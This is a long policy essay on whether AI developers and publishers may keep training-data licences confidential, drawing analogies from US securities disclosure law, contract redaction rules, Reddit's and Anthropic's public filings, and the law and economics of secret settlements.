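Barring waivers for the deal's existence and content type is the hardest choice to dispute, since developers already report on the EU form whether they have licences and what types of content those licences cover. Publishing these facts for each licence would add detail with little downside.

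The licensor's name is the most debatable item. A licensor that has already announced the deal loses nothing when the developer names it, but one that is negotiating with other developers may lose a lot. Opponents of waiver would reject a one-year delay in naming the licensor, while supporters of contractual freedom might want the delay to last as long as the licence. The right delay depends on how quickly secrecy loses its commercial value, which probably varies from deal to deal.

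A range for the volume is useful only if it is narrow. If an article averages 600 tokens, the group's 4 million articles contain 2.4 billion tokens, which falls in the EU form's middle band for text. An archive 4,000 times as large would fall in the same band. A researcher would learn much more from a range of 2 to 5 billion, which would still hide the exact figure.

The case for letting the parties withhold the price is fairly strong, because the authors with the clearest claim to know it already have a right under EU law to find out what their own works earned. Other publishers have no such right, so anyone who thinks those publishers would benefit from published prices will disagree with this row.

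Competition authorities can demand a contract if they suspect a problem, but they may not suspect one if nobody knows that the deal is exclusive. Their power to demand it may therefore not justify letting the parties waive disclosure of exclusivity. Whether they should be able to waive disclosure of limits on use is harder to decide. A freelancer who let a newspaper keep her work only for its own archive would want to know if the newspaper's contract allows an AI developer to train on it, yet publishing every restriction could reveal the developer's plans. Giving the terms only to the regulator protects those plans but leaves the freelancer dependent on the regulator's help.

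The main objection to the personal data row is the burden it could place on the developer, since a public notice could prompt thousands of people to ask whether an old court report names them. But data protection law already gives people rights over their data, and the notice would only make those rights easier to use.

### Can regulators keep up?

Critics doubt that regulators have the staff to supervise training transparency. The UK's technology secretary told the House of Lords committee that Ofcom, the communications regulator, may not have the resources to do so. No better-placed body appears in the committee's evidence, though the evidence cites a 2023 government review that recommended that the Intellectual Property Office help guide AI companies on copyright.

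EU countries have also been slow to build their enforcement systems. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This matters less for training data, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published thin summaries or none. While the office is still seeking adequate public summaries, it may have little time to read confidential ones.

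Supporters can reply that licences are much easier to supervise than scraped data. A developer with 60 licences would file 540 entries if each licence had the nine items in the table, but it might list 200,000 scraped domains. Answering rights holders' questions would take more work. If 50,000 of them each sent one query a year and each query took 15 minutes to answer, the regulator would need 12,500 hours, or about eight full-time staff. Searching for individual pictures would take far longer than checking licensors' names, so the staffing objection is stronger against those searches.

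Private enforcement could reduce the burden. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, told the committee that public regulation brings bureaucracy and enforcement costs, and recommended exploring duties that private parties could enforce themselves. This would suit a photographer whose question had gone unanswered, but not a researcher, who might have no legal claim, or anyone who could not afford to sue.

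### Can outsiders trust a confidential file?

Outsiders can correct errors in a disclosure only if they can see it. If Amazon left The New York Times out of a public list of licensors, any reader who knew about the deal could point out the omission. Only officials could check a confidential list, and they might not notice.

The regulator could solve part of this problem by asking the licensor as well. If the developer reported 900,000 photographs from the Irish group and the group reported 1.2 million, one of them would have to explain the difference. But this check would not reveal a mistake both parties had made, such as wrongly assuming that the group owned all its photographs. The freelancers who took the photographs are most likely to notice that mistake, but they would not see the file. Supporters of confidential disclosure therefore have good reason to want the name, content type and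 archive dates published, and only the rest kept in the file.

Penalties could also make developers more careful. The British Copyright Council proposed that if a developer failed to publish a report on its use of copyright works, courts should presume that it had used the claimant's work unless it proved otherwise. A legislature could apply the same presumption to a developer that gave the regulator a false or incomplete file. The photographer would benefit without reading the file, although someone would still have to discover the error or omission.

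### How "commercially sensitive" expands

The parties may also try to keep more and more items private. Suppose a statute lets them withhold anything "commercially sensitive", and the Irish group and the developer withhold the price. They then argue that the volume would help rivals estimate the price, that the group's name would help rivals estimate the volume, and that the content type and dates would help rivals guess the name. Each argument sounds reasonable, but if all of them are accepted, the public knows only that the developer has a licence. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identified trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the AI Act, even though the Act protects legitimate secrets.

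A closed list would prevent most of this. If the statute allowed the parties to withhold only the price and the expiry date, and to delay the name for a year, they could not also withhold the volume by calling it sensitive. But a closed list won't suit every deal. A publisher that feared violence against its staff might have good reason to keep its name private for longer. The law could let a regulator grant individual exceptions and publish how many it had granted, though developers with good lawyers would probably submit most of the applications.

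Developers would also press the legislature to lengthen the list. Technology industry witnesses before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee preferred general summaries to detailed disclosure, and OpenAI argued that naming individual works or web addresses would threaten trade secrets. These objections apply more to scraped data than to the name of a newspaper that signed a contract, but a legislature might not distinguish between the two. Opponents of waiver could reasonably prefer a rule without exceptions because it leaves less to negotiate. But a rule that also forced developers to publish prices would attract more opposition from publishers and might never pass.

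## Who may give up a protection: what securities law allows

Since 1933, US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to disclose facts about their business. Some investors would accept less information in return for a better price, so courts have had to decide whether a well-informed buyer may waive that protection. A similar question arises when a large publisher agrees to keep an AI licence secret.

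### What a buyer of shares cannot sign away

Section 14 of the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new securities, voids any contract term that binds a buyer "to waive compliance with any provision" of the Act or the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs later trading, has nearly the same wording but protects "any person", so it covers sellers too. Congress put similar anti-waiver clauses in three later statutes on bonds, investment funds and investment advisers, according to the SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025).

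Suppose a company offers a retired banker a 5 percent discount on new shares if he promises not to sue over anything false in the prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. He understands the offer and accepts it. If the prospectus turns out to be false, he can still sue, because section 14 voids even a knowing waiver by the person the law protects. The homeowners in *Bickel*, by contrast, lost because they had waived a deadline that mainly protected them.

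A training data law could borrow this wording in a single sentence. That would settle whether a publisher can promise never to ask a developer about the publisher's works, a question AB 412 left open. It would not affect a licensing exemption, because such an exemption does not depend on a waiver.

### Arbitration clauses

The anti-waiver clauses do not protect every right in the two statutes. In *Wilko v. Swan* (1953), a customer accused a brokerage of misleading him about some shares, but he had agreed in advance to settle disputes by arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court let him sue, holding that the right to choose a court was a "provision" of the Securities Act that he could not waive.

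In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), however, the Court read section 29(a) as barring waiver only of the substantive duties the statute imposes, such as the duty not to deceive. The section that lets federal courts hear these cases imposes no duty, so a customer could waive it. *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989) applied the same reasoning to section 14 and overruled *Wilko*.

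Those cases involved brokers and their customers. On 17 September 2025, the SEC extended the reasoning to companies and their shareholders. A company going public usually asks the SEC's staff to clear its registration statement for a particular date. A clause forcing shareholders to arbitrate could have put that clearance at risk, but the SEC announced that it would no longer do so. The commissioners voted 3 to 1, according to Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements* (2025). Covington's *The SEC's Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025) calls the new policy a "dramatic change" and warns that state corporate law may still limit these clauses. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, amended its law in 2025 in a way that may prohibit them.

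The SEC relied partly on *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), in which the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though each claim would cost more to pursue than the claimant could win. If 10,000 shareholders each lose $500 and the case costs $200,000 to prove, they can sue together for $5 million, but none would spend $200,000 alone to recover $500. The company still has a duty to tell the truth, but its shareholders have little means of enforcing it and depend on the SEC to act for them.

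Under the policy statement, the SEC's staff will still check that a company properly discloses its arbitration clause to investors. The statement does not cover terms that may limit investors' substantive rights. The SEC acknowledged that it supervised the arbitration in *McMahon* and *Rodriguez* and would not supervise arbitration between a company and its shareholders, but it concluded that this difference did not matter.

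A ban on waiving AI disclosure could leave the same gap. If AB 412 had become law, a developer could have required a publisher, as a term of a licence, to take any complaint about an unanswered request to private arbitration. The publisher would still have been entitled to an answer, but others might never have learned that the developer refused to give one. California could not easily have prevented this, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. Congress could prevent it, but only through clear statutory language. A photographer who never signed the licence could generally still go to court.

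### Deals between companies with good lawyers

US appeals courts disagree about how far a sophisticated buyer can limit its own protection. The dispute usually concerns a non-reliance clause, in which the buyer states that it is not relying on anything the seller told it outside the written contract.

In *Harsco v. Segui* (1996), Harsco had bought a business under a contract that listed the sellers' promises in detail and said they made no others. Harsco later alleged that the sellers had misled it in other ways. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the claims that went beyond the contract. Harsco and its advisers had negotiated which statements it could rely on, and it could still sue if any of those were false. The judges added that a similar clause might be void under section 29(a) if the seller had made only one vague promise.

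The Third Circuit, whose territory includes Delaware, was less willing to enforce such a clause in *AES v. Dow Chemical* (2003). AES, a power company, had disclaimed reliance on statements outside the contract when it bought a business that included a Dutch power project. It later accused Dow of deceiving it about the project. The court held that the clause could not automatically defeat the fraud claim, because that would amount to waiving the duty not to defraud. But the clause counted as evidence against AES, which would have to explain why its reliance was reasonable despite the disclaimer.

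Even the Second Circuit let Harsco give up only its own claims. Neither case concerned what a company must tell the rest of the market, and a seller could not use either ruling to justify leaving facts out of a public filing.

*Harsco* suggests a sensible rule for request rights. A large publisher could waive its right to ask a developer about its works if the licence listed which articles the developer had already used and in which models. The publisher could sue if the list was false. A general assurance that the developer "respects copyright" would be too vague to replace the right. The publisher would be exchanging one source of information for another, which is easier to defend than letting it give up the right for nothing. The photographer with pictures in the archive would keep her own right to ask.

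### Buyers who do not need a prospectus

Securities law generally identifies in advance some kinds of buyer to whom companies can sell without a public filing, rather than leaving sophisticated investors to waive disclosure. The Securities Act exempts private placements, which are sales by a company that do not involve a public offering.

The Supreme Court explained who qualifies in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). The company had sold nearly $2 million of unregistered shares to employees, including a bakeshop foreman, a stenographer and a vet. It argued that the offering was not public because it had offered the shares only to key employees. The Court held that the exemption depends on whether the people receiving the offer can "fend for themselves", and that these employees did not have access to the kind of information that a registration statement would contain, although senior executives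 might.

The SEC has since written rules that are easier to apply. Under one, Rule 506(b), a company can sell to any number of "accredited" investors without having to give them specified information. Banks generally qualify, as does a person with a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. The company can also sell to up to 35 other people who understand the investment or have an adviser who does, but it must give them the specified information.

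Rule 144A covers resale to large institutions, which generally need at least $100 million invested in securities. If the issuing company does not publish regular reports, a buyer must have the right to obtain a short description of the company's business and its recent financial statements. The rule therefore replaces a duty to publish with a right to request information. Fraud laws apply to all these sales.

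The European Commission justifies the light disclosure duty for licensed data by saying that the licensors already know about the agreements, which is similar to the reasoning in *Ralston Purina*. But the Supreme Court asked whether everyone who would lose the protection had access to the information. A newspaper that licenses its archive has that access, but its freelancers and outside researchers don't. A company making a private placement can also check each buyer, whereas a developer that licenses 900,000 photographs may have no list of the people who took them.

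The private placement rules are also meant to keep unregistered securities away from the public. A buyer typically has to wait six months or a year before reselling them on the open market. Otherwise a company could sell to a bank, and the bank could resell to pensioners the next day. AI licences have no such waiting period. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can use what it learned from the archive. A model that a bank trains on licensed reports for its own analysts is more like a private placement. A legislature could more easily exempt that model from a duty meant to inform users, though the exemption would not help a freelancer who wrote one of the reports.

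### Contracts that companies must file

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its accounts and, under Item 601(b)(10) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, file its material contracts, which anyone can read online for free. The rule mainly covers contracts outside the ordinary course of business, but it also covers ordinary ones on which the business substantially depends. A fact is generally material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

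The company may redact a term if it is not material and is the kind of information the company treats as private or confidential. A confidentiality clause helps to meet the second condition but not the first. For example, a publisher that earned 30 percent of its revenue from one AI licence would struggle to argue that the total fee was immaterial, even if the parties had agreed to keep it secret.

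Companies used to apply to the SEC for permission and justify each redaction. Since 2019 they have been able to redact without permission, though SEC staff can ask for the full text afterwards. The SEC has also relaxed the test, which at first required a company to show that publication would probably harm it competitively.

Readers can see where a company has removed text from a contract. According to Foley Hoag's *SEC Staff Issues Additional Guidance on Exhibit Redactions*, the company must state in its exhibit list and on the contract's first page that it has omitted parts of the contract, and must put brackets where the text is missing. Developers could adapt this existing practice to give public notice when they withhold a licensor's name.

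The rule on filing contracts would be a poor model for deciding which facts about training data to publish, because it requires disclosure only of what matters to investors. The name of a regional newspaper will rarely affect the value of a developer's shares, but it may be the only fact a freelancer needs.

### How Reddit's licences became public

Reddit went public in March 2024, after it had started selling access to its users' posts. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft of the prospectus dated 5 February, stated that in January the company had signed data licences worth $203.0 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reddit expected at least $66.4 million of that revenue in 2024, equal to about 8 percent of its total revenue for 2023. Reddit did not name the licensees in that passage.

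The draft was confidential at first. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says a company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Some investors knew about the licences earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Is Said to Sign AI Content Licensing Deal Ahead of IPO* (2024) reported on 16 February that Reddit had told prospective investors about a contract worth about $60 million a year with a large AI company. Reuters then identified Google as a licensee at that price, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*.

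Readers could combine the two figures to estimate how much Reddit's other licences contributed to its guaranteed minimum. If Google paid the full $60 million in 2024, the others accounted for only about $6.4 million. The estimate is rough because Reddit gave a minimum for one calendar year, while Reuters reported an annual figure from unnamed sources.

404 Media wrote that Reddit's filing confirmed much of what its users had feared about the sale of their posts. Users learned that the sales were large and that Reddit expected its data to help train future language models, but the passage on licences did not identify the buyers or give the terms. Reddit reserved some shares for its users and moderators, so a few of them could read the prospectus as potential investors. Someone who had posted about her illness years earlier and had no interest in shares got the same information only because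 the filing was public.

The size of the licensor also mattered. At $60 million a year, Google's licence was worth about 7 percent of Reddit's 2023 revenue, but only 0.02 percent of the $307 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for that year. Alphabet's investors could ignore a licence that Reddit's investors needed to know about. Securities law is therefore more likely to expose an AI licence through the licensor than through a large developer, though this works only if the licensor sells shares to the public. Academics, for example, learned about Microsoft's deal with Taylor & Francis from an update that the publisher's parent company gave to investors.

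Privately owned licensors have no such duty. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the magazine publisher's former chief executive, Roger Lynch, had disclosed its multi-year licence with Meta. Condé Nast belongs to Advance, a private company that was also Reddit's principal shareholder when Reddit went public. Reddit disclosed the value of its licences in its prospectus, but the public learned of Condé Nast's licence because Lynch mentioned it.

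### Filings by AI developers

A developer's confidential contracts can also become public when the other party sells shares. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. By then, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* observed, investors knew about Anthropic's largest known contract because SpaceX had disclosed it in a public filing. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice.

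That contract was for computers, but the same thing could happen to a data licence. A confidentiality clause with the usual exception for legal duties would not prevent it. A developer that wants to keep a licence private therefore has to consider whether the publisher might later go public or be bought by a listed company.

Anthropic's full filing followed on 26 October. Nearly 100 pages of it cover risks to investors, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). Anthropic defends its acquisition and use of training data as fair use, but warns that it could still be liable for copyright infringement. Shareholders need this warning because a large damages award would reduce the value of their shares. A novelist would rather know whether her books are in the data, and she cannot learn that from a general warning about lawsuits.

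Ten days after the filing, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reported Anthropic's deal with The Associated Press. The deal may greatly interest other publishers, since Anthropic had previously relied on fair use while its rivals paid for news. Investors may not need to know the price, because a $10 million licence would equal about 0.001 percent of the $965 billion valuation that InterCapital gives for Anthropic.

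### Agreements that stop people talking to the regulator

Securities law is strictest about contracts that keep information from the SEC. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first used the rule against a company's confidentiality agreement in 2015. KBR, an engineering company, had made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no one whom the statement had stopped from reporting, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty. In 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements it had asked clients to sign when settling disputes. Clients who signed could answer the SEC's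 questions but could not contact the SEC on their own initiative.

AI licences can have the same defect. The DefinedCrowd form makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but not for voluntary reports. If a publisher suspected that a developer had falsely stated on the EU form that it held no licences, no law would oblige the publisher to tell the AI Office. The publisher might breach the confidentiality clause if it volunteered the contract as proof.

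Rule 21F-17 would help only if the facts also suggested a breach of securities law, such as a developer telling investors that it had licensed all its data when it had scraped half of it. The EU has a broader protection for people who learn of wrongdoing through their work. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive expressly bars any agreement, including one to arbitrate, from waiving the rights it gives. The directive protects individuals, such as a publisher's employee, rather than the publisher as a company.

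Supporters of waiver could accept a similar rule for licences without giving up much, because a clause that stops someone from reporting a false disclosure protects no legitimate secret. The developer's rivals would learn nothing from a confidential report to a regulator, and the parties could still keep the price and even the licensor's name from the public.

### Do investors gain from mandatory disclosure?

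These rules would be a weak precedent if mandatory disclosure did not benefit investors. In *Empowering Investors* (1998), the law professor Roberta Romano argued that there was little evidence of a benefit. She proposed letting each company choose which securities regulator's rules would govern it, including those of a US state or another country. The company would have to tell investors its choice and could change it later only with shareholders' approval. Investors who disliked the choice would pay less for the shares, so companies would have reason to choose rules that investors valued.

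Later evidence weakened part of her case. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, studied a 1964 law in which Congress extended disclosure duties to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers and not on an exchange. Companies listed on an exchange had been subject to these duties since 1934, so the economists could compare companies that the change affected with listed companies that it did not.

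In the weeks when the most affected companies announced that they had begun to comply, their shares rose about 3.5 percent more than would normally be expected. Over the longer period from the law's proposal until it took effect, these companies outperformed similar listed companies by between 11.5 and 22.1 percent, after adjustment for standard measures of risk.

The results suggest that investors valued the duty and that many companies had not been disclosing enough voluntarily. But Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was a transfer from managers and other insiders, who may have found it harder to benefit themselves once they had to disclose more. Such a transfer does not make insiders and shareholders richer overall. The longer period also gives other events more time to affect share prices, although the comparison with listed companies should remove some of their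 influence.

Redaction also has a measurable cost. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarises a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public in the US between 1996 and 2011. About 40 percent had redacted details such as prices, deadlines or technical specifications from at least one material contract.

Shares in a newly listed company usually rise on their first day of trading, by an average of about 21 percent in this sample. The rise benefits whoever bought the shares from the company, which could have charged more for them. The rise was about seven percentage points larger among companies that redacted, after the researchers accounted for other known causes. A company that sold $100 million of shares would therefore have given up roughly another $7 million. Companies that redacted also took 13 days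 longer on average to complete the process, and their share prices remained more volatile for three years.

Yet in the three years after going public, these companies were more profitable than others in their industries and their sales grew faster. They also tended to raise more of their money later, once investors had seen their results. Boone concludes that they accepted a lower price at the start to protect information that was useful to them.

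This gives some support to the case for waiver. But the companies that redacted were younger, spent more on research and faced more competition, so they may have grown faster for reasons other than secrecy. During the study period, they also had to persuade the SEC that each redaction was justified. A developer that could withhold anything it liked might hide more and benefit less from it.

In 1999, the law professor Merritt Fox objected to Romano's proposal for a different reason. When a company discloses useful information, its competitors can use it. This hurts the company, but for the economy as a whole the competitors' gain may offset the company's loss. A company that could choose its own rules would therefore disclose too little, even if its investors priced its shares perfectly. Fox's argument applies to AI licences with little change, since developers and publishers also want to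 keep information from their rivals.

### Who pays for silence?

Investors can make a company pay for withholding information, which most people affected by training data cannot do. If investors see a redacted contract and think there is a one in five chance it hides a problem that would cut the stock's value by $5 a share, they will pay about $1 less for each share. For a company selling 10 million shares, redaction then costs $10 million, so the company will redact only if secrecy is worth more than that.

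Photographers can also lose money when a developer does not disclose its training data, as the 1,000 outsiders did in the earlier example. But their loss does not reduce the developer's income, because most of them buy nothing from it.

Romano would let companies choose their disclosure rules because the people who receive the information can refuse to invest or demand a discount. People affected by AI licences may lack that power, which weakens any argument from her proposal to those licences. If a newspaper has already licensed a photographer's pictures, she has nothing left to withhold, and a woman named in an old court report never had anything to bargain with.

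Some outsiders are more like investors because they can negotiate a price that reflects the secrecy. A well-known novelist choosing between publishers could ask for a higher advance from one that she knew signed secret AI licences. A film studio can pay less for a model whose developer will not describe the sources of its training data. A legislature could let these people negotiate for themselves, much as it lets large institutions buy unregistered securities. But it would first have to ensure that the novelist knew about the licence, and it could not assume that an unknown writer had the same bargaining power.

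A defender of waiver might object that bargaining power can't explain who may waive disclosure, because investors have more of it than any other group that receives disclosure, and Congress still forbids them to waive it. Securities law does exempt many sales to pension funds from registration, but it forbids the funds to waive the rules against fraud. The reason may be that a prospectus is expensive to prepare and a pension fund can replace it by asking its own questions, but those questions don't protect the fund if the answers may be lies. An AI law could likewise let a publisher waive a report that it can replace with an audit, but not the developer's duty to answer truthfully.

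Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing says little about risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. The two documents would differ in what counts as material. A licence for a few thousand medical photographs could be too small to mention to shareholders, but important to the patients who appear in them. The public prospectus would also need its own anti-waiver clause covering people outside the contract, because section 14 protects only a person "acquiring any security", and the patients are not acquiring one.

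## Whether private deals hide harm to others: the record of secret settlements

Patients pictured in a licensed set of medical photographs may never learn that the licence exists. Similarly, people hurt by a defective product have often not known that someone hurt before them had settled in secret. In a settlement, a person gives up a legal claim, usually for money. Many settlements also require the person to keep quiet about what happened.

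In October 2000 a Remington rifle went off while a mother in Montana was unloading it, and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus Barber. A rifle of the same model had shot another Montana boy 12 years earlier, as Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]* recount. His family sued, and a federal court sealed the record, which included evidence that Remington knew the rifle was defective. Gus's father believes his son might still be alive if the court had kept the record open.

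Secret settlements are a useful comparison for secret AI training deals, although a secret newspaper licence is unlikely to cause deaths. Legislatures and courts have spent decades deciding which facts the parties to a settlement may hide, and researchers have begun to measure what happens when the law limits that secrecy.

### Why a defendant pays for silence

*Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models a defendant that has harmed one person who knows it, and perhaps a second who does not. The second person will sue only if she learns that the defendant may be to blame. She is certain to learn this if the first case goes to trial, less likely if it ends in an open settlement, and least likely if the settlement is secret.

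In a simplified version with invented figures, a trial would cost the defendant $600,000 in damages and $100,000 in legal fees. A claim by the second person would cost the defendant another $500,000, of which she would keep $400,000 after both sides paid their lawyers.

| How the first case ends | Chance that the second person finds out | Most the defendant would pay to settle the first case | Second person's expected recovery |
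|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 100% | No settlement | $400,000 |
| Open settlement | 60% | $900,000 | $240,000 |
| Secret settlement | 20% | $1,100,000 | $80,000 |

If the first case goes to trial, the defendant expects to spend $1.2 million on the two claims together. An open settlement leaves it with a 60 percent chance of paying $500,000 later, an expected cost of $300,000, so it will pay the first claimant up to $900,000. A secret settlement reduces that expected cost to $100,000, so the defendant will pay her up to $1.1 million, $200,000 more than in an open settlement.

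Most of that money comes from the second claimant. Secrecy cuts her expected recovery by $160,000, and the other $40,000 comes from legal costs the two sides no longer expect to pay. As in the original model, the first claimant makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and captures the whole gain, so the defendant's expected spending stays at $1.2 million. A defendant with more bargaining power would keep some of the gain.

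In the full model, the first claimant does not know how strong her case is or whether there is a second victim. She can offer the defendant a choice between an open settlement and a more expensive secret one. A defendant with no other victims has no reason to pay more for secrecy, so the defendant's choice can reveal whether it expects another claim.

Daughety and Reinganum favoured letting judges decide case by case whether to allow secret settlements, rather than a legal ban. In the example, the two claimants together gain $40,000 from secrecy, even though one of them loses badly.

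### When the same fault harms many people

The result changes if the defendant is equally to blame in both cases. *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) examines this situation, in which the outcome of the first case also helps the second claimant judge the strength of her own. The first claimant still gains from secrecy, but by less than the second claimant loses. The average defendant also gains from secrecy.

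Secrecy also reduces the total expected cost of trials in this model, which is a benefit. But a company that expects to pay for less of the harm it causes has less reason to prevent that harm. Using a related model, Daughety and Reinganum (2003) found in *Secrecy and Safety* that a company's use of confidential settlements lowers the average safety of its products.

Their 2002 article suggests that judges should presume against secrecy when the same fault is likely to have harmed several people. A judge could require evidence, under penalty of perjury, that nobody else is in the claimant's position. If the parties had signed a private contract instead, a court could refuse to enforce it once similar victims came forward.

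Copying works for AI training fits this second model fairly well. A developer that downloads a pirate library takes every book in it in the same way, so what one author proves will help the next. A newspaper that licenses one freelancer's photographs without the right to do so has probably done the same to others. A statute could require the newspaper and the developer to swear, before they keep the licence secret, that they know of no photographer whose work was licensed this way, but that would give them good reason not to look for one.

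### Fiss, Luban and the defenders of settlement

In *Against Settlement* (1984), the law professor Owen Fiss objected even to settlements that aren't secret. He argued that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values as well as to resolve disputes, and that a settlement can deprive the public of a ruling. He also doubted that both sides really consent, since a claimant who can't afford to wait may accept a low offer.

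Fiss's main objection to settlements is a reason for more trials, but publishing training data would not address it. When a record label settles with an AI developer, no judge decides whether the developer needed permission, so other labels remain uncertain however much the two companies disclose.

David Luban's 1995 criticism bears more directly on disclosure. According to Daughety and Reinganum, he listed products whose alleged defects had stayed hidden behind sealed settlements or protective orders, including breast implants, pickup trucks and heart valves. Arthur Miller had argued in 1991 that in many such cases the sealed settlements did not cause the further harm. Resolving this disagreement for any one product would require establishing what regulators and customers already knew and what they would have done with the sealed documents.

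Defenders of secret settlements also rely on freedom of contract. They argue, as *Illuminating Secrecy* summarises it, that defendants value silence and claimants gladly accept money for it. Some claimants want silence for themselves. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) quotes the lawyer Gloria Allred, who wrote that many victims of sexual assault do not want relatives or future employers to know what happened. Other lawyers for victims warn that their clients would find it much harder to get any compensation if they could not sell their silence.

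In the model, a ban would cost the first claimant $200,000, which supports the defenders in her case. But none of these arguments removes the second claimant's $160,000 loss. The privacy argument is also weaker for a newspaper licensing its archive than for a victim of assault, although the people named in the archive may have privacy interests too.

### Which facts the parties may hide

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars judges from issuing orders that conceal information about a "public hazard" and voids any part of a contract that does so. A public hazard is a product, person, procedure or other thing that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Anyone substantially affected, including the news media, can challenge the order or contract. The Act covers contracts in general, so it could in principle apply to a data licence, though its definition of a hazard fits a defective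 tyre much better than an archive containing a freelancer's photographs.

Under Texas Rule 76a, court records are presumed to be open. A judge can seal them only after public notice and a hearing, and only if a specific and serious interest in secrecy clearly outweighs that presumption and any likely harm to public health or safety. The rule also treats unfiled settlements as court records if they restrict information about matters likely to harm public health or safety. The parties can still hide the amount paid.

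The federal district court in South Carolina has a simpler rule, which forbids sealed settlement agreements. The rule covers only agreements filed with the court, so the parties can avoid it by dismissing the lawsuit and putting their promises of silence in a private contract.

California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1001* bars settlements from restricting disclosure of the facts behind claims of sexual assault and harassment, discrimination at work, and harassment or discrimination by landlords. Any term that restricts such disclosure has been void since 2019. The parties may still keep the amount secret. The claimant can also ask for a term that hides her identity, unless a public body or official is a party to the settlement.

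Section 1001 applies only after someone has filed a lawsuit or an administrative complaint. A training data law with the same limit would not cover most licences, because developers and publishers usually sign them without a lawsuit.

Congress instead made timing the test in the Speak Out Act of 2022, which voids secrecy and non-disparagement clauses about sexual harassment or assault only if the parties agreed to them before the dispute arose. A new employee who signs such a clause cannot know what she is promising to hide, whereas a woman who settles afterwards knows and can demand money for her silence.

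A publisher signing its first AI licence is in some ways closer to the new employee. It may promise secrecy before it knows whether the developer will keep to the agreed uses or has already scraped the same articles. A statute modelled on the Speak Out Act could void the promise where it would hide a later breach, but still let the publisher agree to silence when it settles that breach. The freelancer would gain little, since she signs neither agreement.

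### Do cases still settle without secrecy?

Researchers still don't know how many legal claims end in non-disclosure agreements, or what those agreements usually contain (Stanford Law School, 2026). *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, 2004), a report from the federal courts' research agency, found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 of 288,846 civil cases, or 0.44 percent, and in 1.35 percent of copyright cases. The count leaves out secret settlements that the parties never file with the court, which are much more common.

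In 97 percent of the sealed cases, the public could still read the complaint, which sets out the accusation. Reagan and colleagues found that the seal generally hid only the amount of the settlement.

In their 2026 study of more than 2 million federal cases, Engstrom and colleagues found that judges granted at least 90 percent of motions to seal court records. Half of the more than 600 orders they read did not mention the legal standard the judge was supposed to apply. Courts might therefore block very few waivers under a disclosure law that let them approve each one, especially if the developer and the licensor both wanted the waiver and nobody represented the public.

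The best evidence on limiting secrecy comes from California. Critics of the STAND Act, the 2018 law that created section 1001, predicted that defendants would refuse to settle unless victims agreed to stay silent, so cases would drag on or victims would stop suing. Engstrom and colleagues (2025) tested those predictions by comparing more than a quarter of a million cases filed in Los Angeles County before and after the law took effect.

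The researchers found no sharp rise or fall in the number of cases filed, and no sign that cases became significantly longer or more intense. Interviews with lawyers suggested that settlement amounts had not fallen either, though the researchers call that evidence more tentative. They consider several explanations, including that some parties may have ignored or evaded the law and that a settlement may be better than a trial even if it isn't secret. The law also leaves the amount private, which may be enough secrecy for many defendants.

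That last explanation would support requiring developers to publish a licensor's name but not the price. But a developer that dislikes a disclosure rule can often do without the licence, whereas a defendant that refuses to settle has to fight the lawsuit. A rule that hardly affects settlements could therefore still prevent some licences, particularly for data the developer does not badly need.

### A public settlement with authors

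The largest AI copyright settlement so far was public. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had copied. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. The judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, but the claims over the pirated copies were still heading for trial when the parties settled for $1.5 billion.

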